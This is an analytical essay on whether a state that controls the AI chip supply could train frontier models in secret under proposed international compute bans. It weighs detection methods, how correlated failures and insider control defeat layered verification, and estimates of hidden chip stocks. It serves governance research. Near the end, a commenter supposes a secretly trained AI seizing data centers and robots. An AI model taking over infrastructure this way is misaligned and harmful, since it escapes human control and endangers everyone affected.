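# Could a State That Controls the Chip Supply Train Advanced AI in Secret?

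## What secret training needs and what it means to control the chip supply

Researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements that would ban or tightly limit the training of the most advanced AI systems. Nearly all the drafts rely on controlling hardware, because training such a system takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, only a handful of firms can make the chips, and inspectors can count them. An agreement of this kind therefore puts some state or agency in charge of the chip supply. That body tracks each chip from the factory to the building where it runs, and sends inspectors to check what the chip is used for. The same position would help it to train advanced models itself, against the rules it enforces. Whether it could do so without anyone finding out depends first on how many chips, how much electricity and how much time a forbidden training run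 takes.

### Training, chips and power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on a huge body of text or other data. Frontier training is training at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. Almost all of the work in training is multiplication and addition, so people measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, called FLOP (from "floating-point operation"). This computing work and the hardware that does it are both usually called compute.

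The largest training run of 2026 with a published figure seems to be that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, compared with 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and training, still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Such lists go out of date quickly because the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by the institute's estimate.

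AI chips are processors that do a huge number of these operations at the same time. Because chips differ in speed, analysts use Nvidia's H100 as the standard for comparison. It came out in 2022 at $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. A building with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, holds 100,000 H100-equivalents.

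Every chip also needs electricity. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven, and the machinery around it draws additional power. The power needed for a training run is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, required about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 households. Power follows the number of chips so closely that companies sometimes state their compute in watts. OpenAI did so in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the company's compute at 200 MW at the end of 2023, 600 MW a year later and an estimated 1,900 MW at the end of 2025.

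### From chips to FLOP

A single multiplication connects these quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can do at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Real runs fall short of that peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If a competent project reaches 40% of peak, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than half the compute used to train Grok 4 and roughly a third of that used for GPT-6 Astra. The same chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

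At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, which covers the chip and its share of the server, the 100,000 chips would draw roughly 130 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a lower figure of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. Colossus used more. It had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s in February 2025 by Epoch AI's count, so its 300 MW works out to 1.5 kilowatts each. Anything between 100 and 150 MW is therefore a fair estimate for the 100,000 chips.

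Much smaller runs matter too, because some proposals would ban training from 10^24 FLOP upward. The same arithmetic gives the following, with chips priced at $34,000 apiece:

| H100s | Power | Price of the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | $3.4 billion | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | $340 million | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | $34 million | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | $3.4 million | 290 days |

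A 290-day training run is normally a poor choice, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI accounted for this when it estimated how long training runs could usefully get. But a state that has stopped everyone else from training has no competitor to overtake it, so it may accept a slower run if that keeps the site small.

The times in the table are accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Halving the precision of the numbers a chip computes with roughly doubles its speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed when they estimate the cost of training on a newer Nvidia chip. On those assumptions, an H100 would run about two and a half times as fast, and the run on 1,000 chips would take 12 days instead of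 29.

### What the proposals would forbid

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule forbids training or requires permission. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international rules on AI and found that four of them specify a threshold. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set the lowest: they would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and have the authorities approve and monitor anything above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would ban runs above 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both ban runs above 10^27 and require licenses from 10^25.

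The last two columns of the table below apply the conversion to each ban, for a run of 90 days.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Permission or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s that reach the ban in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 | 420 MW |
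| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 | 420 MW |

Some of the proposals also cap the hardware itself. Miotti and colleagues set a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities. They picked so small a number because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, though only 18 days to reach 10^22.

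The highest ban is set at a thousand times the lowest, which greatly changes what a state has to hide. To break a ban at 10^27 within three months, a state has to hide hundreds of thousands of chips and the electricity use of some 350,000 households. It could break a ban at 10^24 with a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

However, a state could break the rule and gain nothing by it. Scher and colleagues note that two well-known 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than their ban would allow. A state that secretly trained at 10^24 FLOP with that year's methods would have risked a treaty for a model no better than ones anybody can download. Methods improve, so the same 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year. Still, the claim that a state "could hide a training run" means little without the run's size and the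 state's purpose.

### The controller

The controller is the state or agency that controls the chip supply chain, knows where chips go, runs or staffs the inspections, and can exempt its own sites.

Chips can be tracked because a few companies dominate the industry. According to Epoch AI, one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most complex machines the factories depend on. A body that gets reports from these firms can follow every new chip through testing and packaging to the data center that installs it, and knows better than anyone what is missing from its records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this kind of tracking, with the power to halt production where it fails, would be enough today to keep new chips inside the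 system.

Whoever runs the inspections chooses which buildings to visit and when, hires the inspectors, and reads what they send back. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

The power to exempt sites would probably rest on military or intelligence secrecy, and it creates a third class of data center. Owners report declared sites to the inspectors and hide undeclared ones. The inspectors know about exempt sites but are not allowed to enter them.

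No government has all of this now. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and with some of its allies it also controls exports of chipmaking equipment, but the most important factories and machines are in other countries. Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up about 6% of 2025's AI chips. The controller is therefore hypothetical, and it could take several forms.

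A single state could control the chip supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024) mention a version of this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If export controls and very strong security around American models preserved the American lead, the US government could govern frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least for a while, without an international agreement. One government would then keep the register, send the inspectors and grant the exemptions.

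Two states acting together could also control the chip supply. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that puts the United States and China on an Executive Council and deliberately supports each country's own efforts to check on the other. They expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips. Secret training under such an arrangement requires one state to deceive the other, or both to agree to deceive everyone else.

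The remaining possibility is that an international agency controls the chip supply. Unlike a state, an agency has no territory or power stations, so it could hardly train a large model without a host government. The likelier danger is that a member state has enough of its own people inside the agency to steer inspections away from its sites.

These differences affect what "secret" means. Training is covert if it breaks the rules in force and the trainer hides it from those entitled to know about it. If a treaty openly lets the controller train large models at exempt sites, training there is not covert, however little outsiders learn about it. Where a single state controls the supply without a treaty, perhaps only its own legislators and courts are entitled to know.

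### Ways to train in secret, and what each leaves behind

A state could train a model in secret in three ways. The first is to use an undeclared data center, whose chips the register lists as destroyed or located elsewhere, or omits entirely. The second is to do unreported work at a known site, declared or exempt, where the chips are where they should be but the account of their use is false. The third is to train one model across many small sites connected by a network, which is called distributed training.

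A secret training run could use a very small share of the chips at a known data center. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Over 90 days, the run would need about 320 H100-equivalents, fewer than one in 2,000 of those on the site. Scher and Thiergart describe a check meant to catch such a run. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. To rule out a 10^24 FLOP run at New Carlisle, the log would have to be accurate to about one part in 2,000 over the three months.

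Scher and Thiergart expect a ban to push cheating toward scattered sites, and they suggest that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. By the conversion above, 64 such sites would reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take 20 rooms with 16 H100s each, the number that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Neither figure includes the time lost to slow connections between sites, so the real numbers would be higher.

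All of these projects have a footprint, meaning the chips, power, buildings and people they need, which could give them away. Chips leave records at the factory, at the packaging plant and with the buyer. A site has walls, cooling equipment and a power supply, and other countries can observe some of these by national technical means. These are satellites, signals interception and other tools that work without the watched state's consent. People can talk, defect or disappear from their field. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for an intelligence service to notice when a group of them stops publishing.

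An undeclared site leaves every kind of trace, including missing chips and a new building. Unreported work at a known site leaves neither of these, so an outsider has to rely on the site's log and staff. Small sites are hard to spot by satellite, but they still need a source of chips, and each additional site needs staff to run it.

### Whose evasion the studies describe

Most published work on this subject is about the opposite case, a state that evades controls run by others. Scher and Thiergart say their report could be read as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would verify each other's compliance, and the evader they have in mind is a well-resourced state facing foreign inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify who operates the control system or model how two powers would check each other's enforcement at home. They assume in their estimates that whoever holds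 the records is trying to find the cheater.

That assumption matters more for some ways of finding a hidden site than for others, depending on whose cooperation they require. Koopmanschap and Barten note this for each method. Satellite imaging needs nobody's permission, so their finding that it reliably reveals sites above about 10 MW should hold whoever runs the inspections, if some other state has satellites and looks. Aircraft need access to the airspace, which a controller can refuse over its own territory. Power monitoring needs the electricity company's records, which a company in the controller's own country would hand to the controller. Chip tracking depends on the register, which the controller keeps. We can therefore learn little about a cheating controller from an estimate that rests on power records or the register, unless someone else holds a copy and has the right to compare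 the two.

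## The view that frontier training is too large to hide

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the strictest of the proposed bans, expect a determined intelligence service to notice any large secret AI project, mainly because of its size. A run at 10^27 FLOP takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and somebody has to make, sell, ship, house, power and cool them. Each of those jobs leaves records and witnesses, and the state has to hide them all because an investigator needs to find only one.

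### Gathering the chips, then looking for the rest

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement starts with chips that owners declare. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into sites it has declared to a new international technical body. It would give that body a register of chip types, quantities and locations, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the register every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without two weeks' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body had certified its destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming to have thrown them away. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of big data centers, and registering those should account for most of the world's supply within days.

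Investigators would next compare the register with several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies such as Dell. The authors think this would work even against classified government programs, which will probably have bought their chips through "traceable channels at some point in the supply chain." Their reasoning seems to be that a secret agency has no chip factory of its own, so an ordinary company must once have sold the chips to it or to a go-between.

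That argument is most convincing for chips bought before anyone expected a ban, when buyers had less reason to disguise a purchase. It is weaker for chips that have changed hands since. According to the same paper, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the maker's record of a smuggled chip may name only the first buyer.

Satellites, power monitoring and informants cover what remains. Inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, for example, to check that the state hasn't converted it into a large data center, which uses about as much electricity. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and asylum for themselves and their families. They might include cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers.

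Each method has a detection floor, the site size below which it no longer finds sites reliably. The table gives the authors' ratings of each method for checking on another state. Its training times are shorter than the 16-bit times given earlier because they use the authors' 8-bit assumption.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline to register | Satellites | Power monitoring | Inspections | Sales records, whistleblowers |
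|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | partial | none | strong | strong |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | none | none | strong | strong |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | none | none | partial | strong |

The deadlines for finding hidden clusters roughly match the time each cluster would need to break the ban. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 12 days, and investigators have ten days to find it. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days, and investigators have 100 days. If they meet these deadlines, a cheater who starts training when the agreement takes effect would be caught before finishing, except at the largest sites, where a run takes only hours.

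The ratings are the authors' own judgment, and the paper gives no success rates for any method. Its rating of sales records for foreign inspectors looks too generous. It calls the records very useful to them for finding clusters of 100 or even 16 chips, but only somewhat useful to home authorities at those sizes, although home authorities would have the complete records and foreign inspectors perhaps only samples. The paper is more careful elsewhere, saying that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but that 1,000 is unclear and anything below 100 may be quite difficult.

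Satellites and power monitoring are the first methods to stop working as sites get smaller, which leaves records, inspections and informants. Those may be enough to detect a foreign evader. But if a state that controls the chip supply kept its secret site to a few hundred chips, the site would be too small for satellites to detect, and the state would face mainly methods that it runs itself.

### Six layers of checks

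Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask whether verification could hold up against a government that was working hard to defeat it. The authors, most of them at the research organization RAND, interviewed 18 experts and came up with six "layers" of checks. They think each layer, fully built, could do the whole job without the others:

1. Security features inside AI chips would record what each chip ran, or stop it from running forbidden work.
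2. Devices on the network would copy a sample of the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors would measure things like power draw, so that an inspector could check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity.
4. Whistleblower programs would encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies would spy.

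For hidden sites, the three technical layers rely on locks and custody checks, because devices attached to known chips cannot find a site nobody knows about. A locked chip could need a license that the inspecting side renews periodically, and would slow down or stop without one. Inspectors would also track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for suspicious sites as supplements to the six, because a state could get around them by building underground or underwater, for instance. But few companies have ever built an underwater data center, so the state would probably have to hire one of them, and its employees could reveal the project.

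The inspectors must establish four things: that owners have described their declared work truthfully, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centers are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A cheater has to get past only one of these checks. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would catch 95% of cheating on three of them and 40% on the fourth. A sensible cheater would choose the fourth, so the scheme would catch only about 40% of cheating. Extra layers of checking therefore help most where the existing checks are weakest.

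### How the odds combine

Baker and colleagues put no probabilities on their layers, so the numbers that follow are illustrative too. Take four methods that each miss a hidden project half the time, which is not impressive for any of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. Four mediocre methods together would find about 94% of hidden projects, and this is why people who favor layers can be confident without trusting any one of them very much.

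The result depends heavily on the methods being independent. If the evader disables two of them, the other two both miss 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If all four fail for the same reason, they usually miss together, and the chance of escape is close to 50%, almost as high as with a single method.

Even a modest overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a single cause, say a well-placed official, blinds all four methods at once. To keep each method's overall miss rate at one half, let each miss 37.5% of the time, independently, when there is no such official. The chance that all four miss is then

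0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^4 ≈ 0.22

or 22%, more than three times the original figure. A fifth method or a tenth would hardly help, because the total cannot fall below the 20% chance that the official is there.

More years of searching should help investigators find a hidden site only if they missed it earlier by chance. An analyst who mistakes a building for a warehouse one year will probably make the same mistake the next.

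### Whether the methods are independent

Some of the six layers seem nearly independent. For example, whether a power sensor detects a project has little to do with whether an unhappy engineer reports it. Other layers overlap, so there are fewer than six independent chances of discovery. Whistleblowing, interviews and much of spying depend on somebody inside the project who is willing to talk or bad at lying. A small team that the state had carefully vetted and kept under watch would weaken all three, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such a team could defeat the personnel-based checks. Surprise inspections also depend on other layers, because inspectors go where satellite images, sales records or informants point them. They are unlikely to visit a site that none of these has picked up.

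Evading one detection method can also make another more likely to succeed. To defeat the security features in chips, a state might need hardware specialists, technicians in the data center and perhaps someone at the chipmaker, and any of them could become an informant. The underwater data center is a similar case. In such cases, the chance of escape could be lower than the 6% calculated by assuming the methods are independent.

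Combining several detection methods works best against an evader who has to break into the system from outside. A controller that issues the licenses for locked chips can license its own hidden ones. If it also keeps the custody records and runs the whistleblower office, a few officials could disable three methods without any technical skill. In the four-method example, that leaves one method and a 50% chance of escape. The officials could still talk, but there would be far fewer of them than the specialists and technicians needed for a break-in.

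Baker and colleagues assume a different situation, in which the verifier is separate from the state under inspection, and they leave open which organizations should do the verifying. Still, one arrangement they describe would help against a controller that cheats. A state would grant its own licenses, but only through a small, known set of chips, and another party would monitor all communication with those chips. That party could not block a license but would know about it.

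Scher and colleagues rely here on the United States and China checking separately. The technical body would have to pass everything it receives to both governments, unfiltered, so neither could discard a record without the other still having it. This protects the evidence better than the right to act on it. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either government could veto a visit to its own territory. The inspected state would also have a say in who the inspectors are, and no state would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

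Baker and colleagues point out that other states could presume a government guilty if it used its veto, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation when a government refuses to cooperate. Those states would still have to decide what to do about a suspicion they could not confirm. If a single state controlled the chip supply without a treaty, no other government would have a copy of the records or a right to ask for a visit.

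### What is not ready yet

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the most cautious verdict on present tools in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their opinion is not entirely independent of the other reports, because Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft agreement, and Miles Brundage, who helped write the six-layer report, also co-wrote this one.

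Their "no" for today mainly concerns what happens inside data centers. Satellites and spies can roughly show a rival's investment in chips and power, which makes it harder for the rival to leave a site out of its declarations, but they cannot reliably show what the chips are computing. A state that cannot hide a large building might therefore still be able to hide the training inside it.

To close that gap, Harack and colleagues describe two systems that use cryptographic commitments, which are short codes computed from data. A code does not reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that the data shown to inspectors is what the chips used. In one system, the AI chips produce the codes using security features that some chips already have. In the other, special network hardware produces them. In either system, the inspectors' tests run in a neutral data center that both sides have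 helped to build and secure, and neither side sees the other's secrets.

The two systems are only partly independent. According to the paper, states could run them side by side as independent mechanisms because the trust in each rests on different hardware. But both need the neutral data center and people to inspect and monitor the hardware. A cheater who corrupted the neutral data center could defeat both systems at once.

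Much of the necessary equipment does not exist or has had little testing. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Secure hardware has a discouraging record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Replacing four million H100s that turned out to be insecure would cost around $120 billion. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for secure controls inside chips. Until then, their plan depends on inspectors at the sites, and if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

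For now, then, states would have to rely on people, and the reports differ on how far they could do so. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are three of the six layers, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of them are. Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based checks quick to set up but less suitable as an independent basis for an agreement.

Distributed training is a more direct problem for this view, because it allows a large project to run without a large site. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to split training among many data centers with little loss, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues say that the growing success of distributed training makes searches for hidden sites less useful. They expect custody checks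 and whistleblowers to remain effective, since a project split among many sites still needs chips and staff. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into distributed training methods. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because they estimate that the size of cluster inspectors need to find would otherwise shrink threefold every year.

They also come close to conceding that a state in control of the chip supply could cheat. They write that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for them. Foreign intelligence may not be able to see inside military facilities, and their draft gives inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites.

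How easily a forbidden run could be hidden also depends on its size. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. A run on 320 H100s, well below that scale, could break the lowest proposed ban in 90 days.

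## The view that a state could keep a small share of the world's chips hidden

A state that secretly trains a small model gains little if everyone else is openly training far larger ones. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a plan based on this idea. Its supplement on covert projects has the most detailed public estimate of how many chips a cheating state could keep. The group thinks a state could hide roughly one in a hundred chips, and that with so few it would need more than a decade to gain a dangerous lead.

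The scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at everything. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. After an initial pause, companies in many countries resume building larger models, under a ceiling the two governments raise together. All AI research becomes public.

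### How many chips

Investigators would start with the big data centers and follow sales records to the rest, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the controls that would accompany the search. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. Each country would also move its existing chips to licensed sites that the other could audit.

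The authors estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so they see a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. They assume that the US government carries out its side of the plan well.

"Unambiguous" is a high standard for the investigators to meet, because American officials might strongly suspect a hidden stock and still have nothing they could show to anyone else. The year's head start also helps the state, which can collect chips before it has to account for them. Scher and colleagues considered letting owners register their chips in stages when the deal begins, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents going first and those above 10,000 getting another 30 days, but warned that this might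 give states more chances to hide some.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The table below uses that figure to convert the percentages into chips. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier conversions.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | What the figure is | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
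| 200,000 | 0.1% | Bottom of the interval | 145 days |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | The covert project in the scenario's storyline | 58 days |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | The authors' median | 19 days |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | Top of the interval | 10 days |

The median of 1.5 million is the number of chips the state could obtain, not adjusted for the chance that someone later finds them.

Astral Codex Ten says that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be 3 million H100-equivalents, twice the median and slightly above the top of the interval. The blog may have rounded up the worst case, since it describes a China that cheats as much as it can. It may also have used a smaller total, since about half of the 200 million chips do AI research and development in the scenario, and 1.5 million is 1.5% of that half. Or somebody may have confused 1.5 million with 1.5%.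 In any case, 98.5% is a pessimistic figure for the share of all chips found. At the median estimate, the share is more than 99%.

Even these small shares would be enough for very large projects. The median stock has more than twice the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle data center. A training run on just 200,000 H100-equivalents would break the most permissive of the proposed bans, at 10^27 FLOP, within five months, and the strictest, at 10^24 FLOP, in about three and a half hours. So this estimate doesn't support the idea that a state couldn't break a treaty in secret. The paper's claim is about whether a state would gain from breaking it.

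### Where a state might put them

The estimate starts from chips because a state that has them can probably find somewhere to run them. Scher and Thiergart agree. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread across many sites, so they recommend tracking chips instead of data centers. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the median stock would fill 300 clusters of that size, which would leave the state with many buildings to staff and keep secret.

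The alternative is one very large site, and the AI Futures Project considers a project under a hydroelectric dam. A dam provides electricity and cold water on site, and heavy construction there would not look unusual. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, 1.5 million H100s would need 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts, which only the largest dams could supply. Newer chips would need much less. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so chips made four years after the H100 might do the same work with 230 to 340 megawatts.

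Even with a dam for power, the state would have to divert the chips and bring in people to install and use them. The electricity the chips used would also be missing from the dam's sales.

### From chips to a dangerous lead

The paper treats an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, produce better systems, and so speed up the research further, as a greater concern than any single training run. A covert project that completed one before anyone else could gain a decisive military advantage. Estimating how long an explosion would take requires relating the number of chips to the speed of research.

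Their model borrows a growth law from economics:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty of further progress

Software efficiency here means how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Improving it gets harder over time because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Research effort depends on labor, from people or AI systems, and on compute for experiments. The modelers assume, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much compute for experiments currently gives about 2.5 times as much research effort.

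A shortage of compute slows research more once AI systems do most of the work, because labor is then plentiful and the main limit is how many ideas the project can test. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a list of open questions by one of the scenario's authors, gives the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The true effect could be larger, because the model assumes that researchers never have to start over with a new kind of AI, which would be especially slow for a project short of chips.

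A rough calculation shows how this could produce a delay of a decade. Suppose that a leading company would have 10 million H100-equivalents for research, a tenth of the world's total for that purpose, and could complete an intelligence explosion in one year. The scenario's covert project has 500,000, or a twentieth as many. If every tenfold cut makes the process six times slower, a twentyfold cut makes it about ten times slower:

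6^(log10 20) = 6^1.3 ≈ 10

The covert project would need around ten years. Using the ends of Larsen's interval gives anything from five years to fifteen.

With the median stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a covert project has between a sixth and a seventh of the company's compute, and the same method gives a delay of only about four and a half years. Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' answer as "somewhere north of a decade" even for a state that has hidden 1.5% of the compute. The rough calculation leaves out the time a covert project needs before its AI systems can do research at all, which may explain part of the gap. Still, tripling the number of hidden chips more than halves the delay in this calculation, and the top of the authors' interval for that number is fourteen times the bottom.

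Plan A tries to lengthen the delay by having the legal companies improve their AI mainly by adding chips, while regulators hold back new algorithms. New algorithms spread, and a covert project could copy them and run them on its hidden chips, but it could not copy a data center.

The possibility of hidden chips fits awkwardly with the scenario's other big commitment, to make all AI research public. In *AI 2040*, a company comes close to a breakthrough in continual learning, which would let AI keep learning while people use it. Because of the transparency rules, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly and argue publicly about whether to allow it. Any covert projects could follow that argument too, and the breakthrough would be "a huge gift to them." Regulators can forbid legal companies to use a published method, but a secret project could still use it.

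### A share that shrinks and an amount that stays

The argument depends on the hidden stock being small compared with everyone else's. The amount of hidden compute can grow even as its share of the world total shrinks, so estimates that give only one of these figures are easy to misread.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it only doubled each year from the start of 2029, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fall from 0.75% of the total to less than 0.1% within three years, though it could still do as many calculations as before. The amount of hidden compute, rather than its share, matters for a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed compute threshold. The share matters more if the worry is that a cheater will overtake everyone else.

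Koopmanschap and Barten independently estimate how many chips a state could hide. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million is 5% of the chips in their count, several times the AI Futures Project's highest share. It is still fewer chips than that group's median of 1.5 million, because the group's scenario is set in 2029, with a total stock ten times larger.

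This limit could be too high or too low. The missing million chips probably belong to many owners in many countries, so no single state could use all of them. But a government could also take chips from a domestic company whose purchases are all on record. Those chips wouldn't be among the missing million, because purchase records show who bought a chip, not where it is now.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which is more than the covert project in the scenario has. But chips that entered China illegally may be running openly there, so this is not an estimate of how many chips the Chinese government has hidden.

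### If everyone else gives up their chips

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a tougher plan than the scenario's and proposed that the two governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. The commenter guessed that if the agreement collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild all this and train advanced AI again. Watching for new chip factories would also be easier than policing research ideas.

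One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling the world's chips could be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would matter far more. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would have 0.05% of the 2029 stock and gain little. In a world that has dismantled its chips, the same project might have most of the working AI compute. The author imagined such a project in 2040, with talks on how to restart AI development still unresolved after years. The project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence likely to follow soon after. The author wasn't sure how such a world would go, and neither side had numbers that could settle the question.

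The commenter replied that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, so a secret project without a new supply would gradually lose computing power. If so, most of the chips hidden in 2029 would have failed well before 2040, unless the state kept some in storage or used them lightly. The commenter also thought that a secret superintelligence would need factories and robots before it could defeat anyone, and that other countries would notice these in a world without much computing or robotics. Plan A might even be more dangerous than such a world, since a secretly trained AI could try to seize some of the vast legal data centers and the robots already at work. Larsen mentions a related criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra legal chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the rules broke down.

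They also disagreed about whether a state would try it. The commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and expected that other countries would then bomb it. The commenter thought the United States and China would both know this and both fear AI, so neither would take the risk. Another participant objected that two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating.

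The 70% figure is one person's guess, with no method behind it. It would also leave a 30% chance of success, which may be enough for a government that expects superintelligence to determine who rules the world. The threat of bombing probably deters such a government more than the chance of discovery does. In Plan A, one author thought it very likely that even a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents would be detected, and expected much better lie detectors and monitoring technology by 2040 to remove most of the remaining doubt. Nobody has yet built those tools to the standard required.

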